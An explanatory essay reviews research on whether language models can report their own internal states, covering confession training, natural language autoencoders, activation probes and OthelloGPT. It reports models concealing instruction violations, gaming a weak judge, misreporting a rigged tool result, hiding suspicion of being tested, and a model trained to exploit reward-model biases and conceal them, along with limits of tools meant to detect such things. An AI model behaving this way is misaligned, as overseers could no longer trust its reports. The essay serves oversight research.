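Temperature illustrates the difficulty, because it takes effect only after the network has computed its scores for the next token. If one token's score is 2 higher than that of its only rival, the program picks it 98 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, but 73 per cent at temperature 2. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. Gemini was right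 at both settings. They counted this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only that a report be accurate and caused in part by the state it describes.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition would count reading a thermometer to learn that you have a fever as introspection. They require a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their study also found that models' reports of their own sampling temperature follow the style of their text. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a "factual" sentence.

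The same researchers then had each model judge sentences written by the others. Models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and neither judgement was better than guessing. These results give no sign that the models had an advantage over an outsider. In principle, a model could have one, because it computed the probabilities from which the program drew each word and could register how often an unlikely word came up.

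*In-Context Neurofeedback* draws on this dispute to design a test in which a model's text reveals nothing about its activations. It told four open models to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and to maximise a score they received after each turn. It did not tell them that a probe computed the score from their activations, for example by measuring how positively they represented the sentence. A model could raise the score only by changing its activations while writing the same words. The effect was in the right direction and statistically significant in only 45 of 120 settings, and it was small even in those. On one set of sentences, the probe's reading rose about as much when the scores were random. The test measures control, not reporting, and a model might be able to report a state that it cannot change.

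Singh and colleagues found that the answers could also be predicted from the text alone in a study of conflicting beliefs. In that study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and used the activations to measure how strongly each model favoured the false answer and the one it had learned. They sorted the measurements into three levels and asked the model to predict the level from examples. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on just the numbers that represent two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer processes them. For Gemma-3-27B, these classifiers predicted the strength of the learned belief with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 48 per cent for the model itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers used something as simple as how common the names are.

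### Where nobody can check the answer

Researchers can avoid such shortcuts when they know the correct answer and can choose their questions. But self-reports would be most useful where no one knows the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that training may fail in those cases.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still showed the diamond in place. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. The designers therefore add a reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computations, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

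People can supply the correct answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads what the predictor represents and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage and the plan would believe, and gives that answer.

| What happens | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
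|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two, both reporters are always right and get the same training score, so the score cannot favour the direct translator. Adding the third case gives the human simulator a higher score, because it matches the mistaken label and the direct translator does not. The argument resembles the one about the copying and early-adding networks, except that these two reporters behave differently outside the training set, where nobody knows which answer is right.

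The argument does not show that training will produce a human simulator. The outcome depends on something other than the score, such as which of the two is easier to learn, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it isn't obvious. They are looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible way to fail is enough for them to reject a method.

One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations that a human would consider possible after seeing the footage, so its answers would change with the state without describing it.

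Because the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study were random, a reporter that described what a person would expect of Macbeth would have scored close to zero, as the original models did. Training on those reports therefore penalises the human simulator, but not a reporter that recalls facts stored during fine-tuning. That reporter would do well on planted preferences, as would one that reads the causes of the model's choices, but the two could differ on other preferences. The models also improved at reporting preferences they already had. This is some evidence that they read the causes of their choices, but the evidence is weaker because those preferences may be easy to guess.

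### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a test of behaviour closer to what developers worry about. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer and then, on request, report whether it had followed its instructions or taken shortcuts. A separate model scored this report, called a confession, only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the answer. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by cheating.

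The model that scored the confessions did not have the correct answers. OpenAI assumes that it is generally easier for a model to give a true account, supported by evidence, than to invent a false one that convinces the scoring model. OpenAI is therefore betting that a truthful reporter is easier to learn, a question that Christiano and colleagues leave open.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 8.8 per cent if it broke them in half of all cases, and 44 per cent if it broke them in a tenth.

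In another experiment, closer to the diamond example, the researchers trained a model with rewards from a weaker model that it could fool. According to a stronger evaluator, the model's answers got worse as it learned to exploit the weak judge, but its confessions became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all its failures. A human simulator would have reported that the answers were good, in agreement with the weak judge. This is evidence that honest reporting can be easier to learn than matching the judge's view, even when the judge makes mistakes.

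It is limited evidence for two reasons. First, as with acknowledged hints, a high rate of admissions means little unless the model rarely confesses when it has obeyed its instructions. Second, the researchers could count the failures only because the stronger evaluator could detect them, so the experiment did not test cases that nobody can check.

Many confessions may not require access to activations either. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its first sentence "(12)", although the sentence has 11 words, and later confessed that it had not met the requirement. Anyone could find this error by counting the words in the letter. Researchers could test whether a confession draws on information beyond the text by giving the same conversation to a second model with the same training and comparing the two confessions,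 as Binder and colleagues did with predictions.

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. If so, they don't count against the method, because a model can't confess to a mistake it has not noticed. But a model that had noticed its mistake and left it out could write the same confession. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the confession about what the model had represented when it answered.

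## Tools that translate activations into words

A second language model, called a verbalizer, could supply some of that evidence by reading the activations of the first model, called the target, and describing them in words. This method doesn't require the target's own account, so errors or deception in that account can't mislead anyone. But the verbalizer is also a language model and can write convincingly about almost anything. Its description may be correct because it read the activations, but it may also have used information from its training or guessed from the question.

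### Asking questions about activations

The simplest verbalizer, Patchscopes, needs no training. Researchers record a model's activation at one token. To find out which city the activation represents, for example, they run a model on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", insert the activation into that run, and take the text the model writes next as the reading.

Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Pan and colleagues, who developed LIT, needed training examples with known answers. They took activations from conversations in which an instruction determined some property of the assistant's replies, such as being about quantum mechanics, and paired those activations with questions about the replies.

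Activation oracles also answer questions, but they are first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that led to an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles at Anthropic and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also made things up confidently. When the researchers asked one about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a theory about memorable brand names.

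### A baseline that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalizers with an input-only baseline. The target read a text about a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer had to state a fact about that subject, such as its currency. Other questions were about athletes' sports, products' makers and the constellations that stars belong to. The verbalizer was always a version of the target. For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the text and the question but no activations.

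| Method | What it received | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations at every token | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation at one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Baseline | Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The scores are the average share of correct answers. LIT must have used the activations, because it had no other source of information about the text. But it only had to extract the subject, the United States, and could then supply the dollar from what it had learned in training. So a correct answer is not evidence that the target had represented a currency.

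Li and colleagues tested whether activations hold enough of the text for this to work. They trained a separate model, an inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations it had produced. They then gave only the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama 3. When the inverter had the activations at every token, Llama answered correctly about 64 per cent of the time on average, the same as LIT. When it had the activation at only one token, the reconstructions were worse, but Llama still matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, though the test does not prove that verbalizers work this way.

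To separate information in the target model from information in the verbalizer, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained some models on their biographies. A verbalizer that passes on information from the target should succeed if and only if the target was trained on these biographies.

| Target trained on the invented people | Verbalizer trained on them | LIT's accuracy across six attributes |
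|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% on all six |
| Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
| No | Yes | 12–45% |

Accuracy depended on what the verbalizer had learned, and it was no lower when the target had learned none of the facts. Many of the correct answers in the last two rows may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in those tests. But the target in the last row had never been exposed to the invented values, so the answers there, including any guesses, came from the verbalizer.

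These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly tested question answering. They show that a verbalizer can pass a common test while revealing only the target's input, but not that every verbalizer does so.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, do not need questions or known answers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here the input is an activation from the target and the code is a piece of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target. One becomes the verbalizer, which turns activations into text, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which turns the text back into activations. Training goes as follows:

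1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes a short summary of what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the target's activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
2. **Description.** The verbalizer receives a new activation, in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description.
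3. **Reconstruction.** The reconstructor sees only the description and estimates the activation.
4. **Adjustment.** The researchers measure the squared distance between the estimate and the original. They adjust the reconstructor to reduce it and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that keep it small. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

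The last three steps repeat many times. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the reconstructions give an error of 3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

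The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so it starts with the target's beliefs, including any false ones about how language models work. If its description agrees with the target's self-report, both may be wrong for the same reason.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still see reasons to prefer the verbalizer to asking the target a follow-up question. The verbalizer receives one activation instead of the whole conversation, so it has less material for working out an answer that the target had not reached. No question prompts it towards a particular answer. And because its reward comes from reconstruction, it might describe an activation honestly even if the target would have lied. These are sensible reasons to expect the two sources to make different errors, but only a comparison with known facts can establish how different those errors are.

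### Checking the descriptions

In one check, the researchers edited a description to see whether the target's behaviour would change to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it normally rhymed with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations at that point, much as Lindsey had injected concepts. The edit succeeded about half the time, giving lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were garbled.

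This is evidence that activations at the end of the first line affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned "rabbit", because a vector made from the word "mouse" might promote "mouse" whatever Claude had planned. It does not support the rest of the description, which quoted a line about painting in a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

A second edit did not name the new answer. A user asked for an odd number, while code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Claude usually chose an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests a weaker reading, that the edit worked like an extra instruction in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised.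 The activation would then affect the choice, but it might not be a belief. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public API.

In two other cases, evidence from outside the autoencoder supported its descriptions. In one, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later relied on that answer. An attribution graph, the kind of diagram researchers used to study addition, showed the same thing. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph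 supports the account of where 491 came from but does not test this interpretation.

In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply and before anything in the prompt clearly pointed to it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The search could easily have found nothing, so this is good evidence that the descriptions had picked up something real.

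### True themes and invented details

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the target is reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract claims from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions and check them against the text. About 64 per cent of claims about the general theme were true, compared with 28 per cent about named entities and 24 per cent about details. For example, the description of a text on Korean historical records had the right subject but included a source that the text did not mention.

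True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to identify individual false claims. The researchers therefore advise looking for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods.

These rates could be measured only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. The more interesting claims are about what the target is thinking, and nobody knows how often those are true. They could be more accurate than the claims about the text, or less.

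### A good score from false sentences

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly from descriptions that are all false. Suppose an activation were a single number, 1 for texts about dogs and −1 for texts about baking. An accurate verbalizer outputs "dogs" for 1 and "baking" for −1. Another verbalizer outputs "baking" for 1 and "dogs" for −1, and its reconstructor has learned to turn those words back into the original numbers. Both pairs of verbalizer and reconstructor recover the activation exactly, so both have an FVE of 1.

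Any other reversible change to the descriptions also leaves the score the same, provided that the new reconstructor first undoes the change. The two steps cancel, as in Anderson's proof about mental images, so the true descriptions cannot score higher than the changed ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes a code based on exact wording unlikely. But these tests would not expose the swap of dogs and baking, because a French translation of "baking" still means baking.

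Whether training produces true descriptions may therefore depend on where it starts. In August 2026, a robustness study tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the control condition, Claude wrote normal summaries for the warm start. In the other condition, it had to write false statements related to the text. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

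| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system with the false start ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the control, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were untrue of the text (the study calls such claims "implausible"). Reinforcement learning made this system's claims very slightly more accurate, but it made the control's claims considerably less accurate while the control's FVE rose.

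The study suggests two reasons why false descriptions can work so well. First, they contain a little truth about the part of the text that matters most for reconstruction. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token was the most important. An autoencoder that started with only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode, as in the example of dogs and baking.

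Training removes some kinds of useless content. In another version, Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. Fewer than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning removed the sentence, which took up space and, because it never changed, carried no information about the activation. Training is less likely to remove a false sentence that changes with the text, because it can still help the reconstructor.

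The study used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's released set-up uses for the same model. Even the study's control made far fewer true claims than the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, and a larger model might recover better from a false start. But the comparison also shows that FVE is a poor guide to whether claims are true, because the Opus autoencoder was more accurate despite its lower FVE of 0.61.

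*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes identifying an activation from explaining what it does, which matters even when a description is partly true. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second, about what the activation does, could be false without affecting the reconstruction. It is therefore better to judge each claim separately, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, than to accept a whole description because the reconstruction was good.

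Researchers are trying to make the training favour true descriptions more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the standard method makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. They point out that a reward for reconstructing a single activation can be the same for descriptions that mean different things. Suppose one description implies that a value is −1 or 1, with equal probability. Another implies that it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, again with equal probability. The best single guess is 0 in both cases and the expected squared error is 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead use a training signal that distinguishes such distributions. In three families of models, it kept the gains in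 usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became much more accurate, but when the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check, so a verbalizer could learn to describe the text accurately while still making unreliable claims about the target's reasoning. Similarly, a reporter that imitates a human checker does well only where the human knows the answer.

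### Information the target could not report

Bazzani and Mossing also found a task on which the activations gave an advantage over the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blogger, the historical period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen read either the text itself or a verbalizer's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's activations from the text. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it was more accurate when it read the descriptions.

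This result is more favourable than those of Li and colleagues, because here the text-only baseline did worse. Qwen's activations seem to have contained information that Qwen did not give when asked. But the verbalizer had extra training, and the same model might also have done better from the text with training for the task. The information was also accessible to outsiders, since from the text alone Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen.

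The descriptions were less helpful in explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 exam questions with a black square next to each correct option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed, and asked a judge to predict the result from the verbalizer's description. Neither their improvements to the autoencoder nor longer training raised the scores on this test much after the first 100 rounds. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances, in which case researchers will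 still have to change the prompt and observe the result.

More training can make an autoencoder less useful. On two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, scores rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstruction kept improving. One test involved identifying a book's period, and the other involved naming the technique behind a mathematical answer.

### Suspicions of being tested

Anthropic has used autoencoders to look for signs that Claude suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate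 of 26 per cent for a set of coding problems and less than 1 per cent for real conversations on Claude's website.

No one can observe directly whether Claude believes it is in a test, so the researchers made changes that should strengthen or weaken such a belief, such as by rewriting prompts to sound more realistic. The rates generally moved as expected. This is evidence that the descriptions respond to something about tests, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this something might not be a belief, because a state that represented artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes.

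The method also missed suspicions that Claude had put in writing. In a scenario where Claude could resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness of a test less often than Claude's own text did. The 50 sampled tokens usually didn't include the passage where Claude wrote about a test, and even the descriptions of tokens next to such a passage often didn't mention one. A description that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model suspects nothing.

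### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test whether a tool detects a hidden motive if they have trained that motive into a model. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret goal and an auditor tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues created such a model in 2025 from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

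Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model. The agent had to work out that the strange behaviours came from the model's knowledge of reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that agents with an autoencoder succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without one succeeded in fewer than 3 per cent, even when they had other interpretability tools. A successful agent typically asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found a description that linked it to known biases of reward models.

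The autoencoder made a clear difference, but most of the audits still failed. If an audit finds a real hidden goal only 15 per cent of the time, finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no such goal. Someone who thought a hidden goal 50 per cent likely should lower that probability only to about 46 per cent after an audit that found nothing, even if audits never raised false alarms. The success rates do not include false alarms, so they cannot show how much a positive finding should raise that probability.

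The verbalizer could also have known about the Oxford study without reading it from the activations, as in Li and colleagues' test with invented people. The researchers did not train the autoencoder on the invented documents, but they made it from copies of the model that had learned them. The description could still give an auditor a useful clue, because the verbalizer could only have inherited this knowledge from the target, but it would not show that the target was using the knowledge when it added the chocolate. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku would help to show whether it was drawing on its own knowledge. If it still mentioned biased reward models, the mentions would not be evidence about those activations.

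Planted goals may also not resemble natural ones. The planted goal came with documents that described it in plain English, so the model had words for it. A goal that developed during ordinary training might have no such description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words, and that an autoencoder might miss it. Results also depended on which layer they read. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included particular biases but not reward models as such. Researchers know which answer to look for when they choose a layer to study a planted goal, but not when they study a natural one.

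The replies in Russian are a useful counterexample, because nobody had planted that fault and the descriptions still led researchers to its cause. But that cause was in the training data, where researchers could find it, and a strategy of deception might leave no comparable evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* observes that the advice to confirm a description by other means is hardest to follow for hidden goals, which auditors most want to detect.

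### Words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, reads activations without using a second model to describe them. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over many positions in text. This gave them, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. The lens lists the words whose patterns are active. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these patterns represent only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Claude can report on them when asked, but is less able to report on the rest. If this is right, even an honest self-report would leave out most of the processing.

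The researchers chose patterns that lead to words, so it is not surprising that Claude can talk about them. Interventions provide better evidence that Claude also uses them. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider". Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer from 8 to 6. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked, so its statement about the language came from a representation that its writing did not depend on.

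The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings can also be noisy because it averages over all positions equally, including unhelpful ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months, rather than on fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without reasoning in its chain of thought. Anthropic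 now monitors its models in production using tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

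## Finding a game board inside a network

Verbalizers describe activations in sentences that someone then has to check for accuracy. Researchers can avoid this step by looking for one piece of information whose correct value they already know. They have done this most thoroughly with OthelloGPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. It cannot describe its own workings because its vocabulary consists only of 60 moves.

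In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so players need to know the current board to tell which moves are legal.

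### From lists of moves to a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares in the order of play. They did not give the network the rules or any sign that a board existed. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

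Memorised games cannot explain the network's legal moves. When the researchers retrained the network without any of the games that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, it still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe can only multiply the activations by weights and add up the results. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, so it can do some computing itself. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

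| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a useful comparison because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. If the nonlinear probe had been working out the board from that information by itself, it should have done much better on the untrained network than it did. Training had evidently put the board into a form that the probe could read.

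To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified its disc as black instead of white. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, since those layers could otherwise restore the original colour from activations that had not changed. Changing a disc's colour changes which moves are legal. If the altered board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal ones and the legal ones that were missing.

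The predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, and the predictions averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 when the activations were left alone. The network could not have remembered the right moves for those boards from its training.

### Mine and yours

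Because the linear probes had done so badly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same network and changed only the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these labels, compared with at most about 75 per cent with black and white.

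A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is "mine" and −1 for one that is "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t in any proportions, but no weighted sum gives their product. The probe's total would have to be above some threshold for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and below it for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the totals for the first two cases add up to the same number as the totals for the other two. A nonlinear probe can multiply m and t. The nonlinearity that Li and colleagues found could therefore belong to their probe, which was converting the network's labels into the ones they used.

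Nanda and colleagues also found evidence for the new labels without using a probe. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even positions in the list every turn.

The new labels also made interventions simpler. The researchers could turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. The predictions then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 using the earlier method and 2.72 without intervention. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 errors without intervention to 0.02.

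Nanda and colleagues say that their results add to the first team's work and do not contradict it. That is fair regarding the board's existence and use, but the answer about its format did change. The first team had asked about colours, a natural choice for anyone looking at a board, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a unit holding the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call the encoding nonlinear, while someone who started from Newton's law might look for the square and call it linear.

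"Linear" may not fully describe the format either. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that separate probes don't account for squares and colours being distinct concepts, and looks for structure that the probes' directions share.

The basic finding holds across several kinds of language model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features. Researchers now use the board probes to study other questions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), for instance, uses them to check whether its descriptions of single units capture the relevant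 features.

### What the moves already reveal

An untrained network is a fairly weak comparison, because it may scramble the moves and make them harder to use. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, which is the accuracy that simple facts about the input already allow. This is a form of input-only baseline. For Othello, Garg's floor uses only who placed each disc and ignores all the later changes of colour. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves:

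share = (probe's accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling here is 1, because the list of moves completely determines the board. With black and white labels, the floor is 0.80 and the linear probe scores 0.74, so the share is −0.06 / 0.20, or −30 per cent. That probe had scored higher than the untrained network, but its accuracy gives no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. With "mine" and "yours", the floor is 0.81, the probe scores 0.99, and the share is 92 per cent.

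Garg applied the same check to other well-known probes, and some did much worse. Researchers had reported reading users' age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model represents them.

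### Three requirements for a representation

A probe's success and an intervention's success are different kinds of evidence, and it helps to say what each is evidence for. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws three requirements from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
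2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property, in which case later steps treat the input as if it had a property that it lacks.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. OthelloGPT meets the first because a linear probe recovers the board in new games far more accurately than Garg's baseline.

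Harding would test the second by removing only that information from the activations and checking whether performance gets worse. This is hard because the same activations carry information about many properties. The Othello interventions replaced the information instead of removing it, which is a more specific test. To succeed, they had to make the network produce the right moves for a particular altered board, and damage to other squares would usually have caused extra errors.

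The network probably doesn't rely only on the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough. But changing the board in the second half of the game still affected the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network seems to use the board as well.

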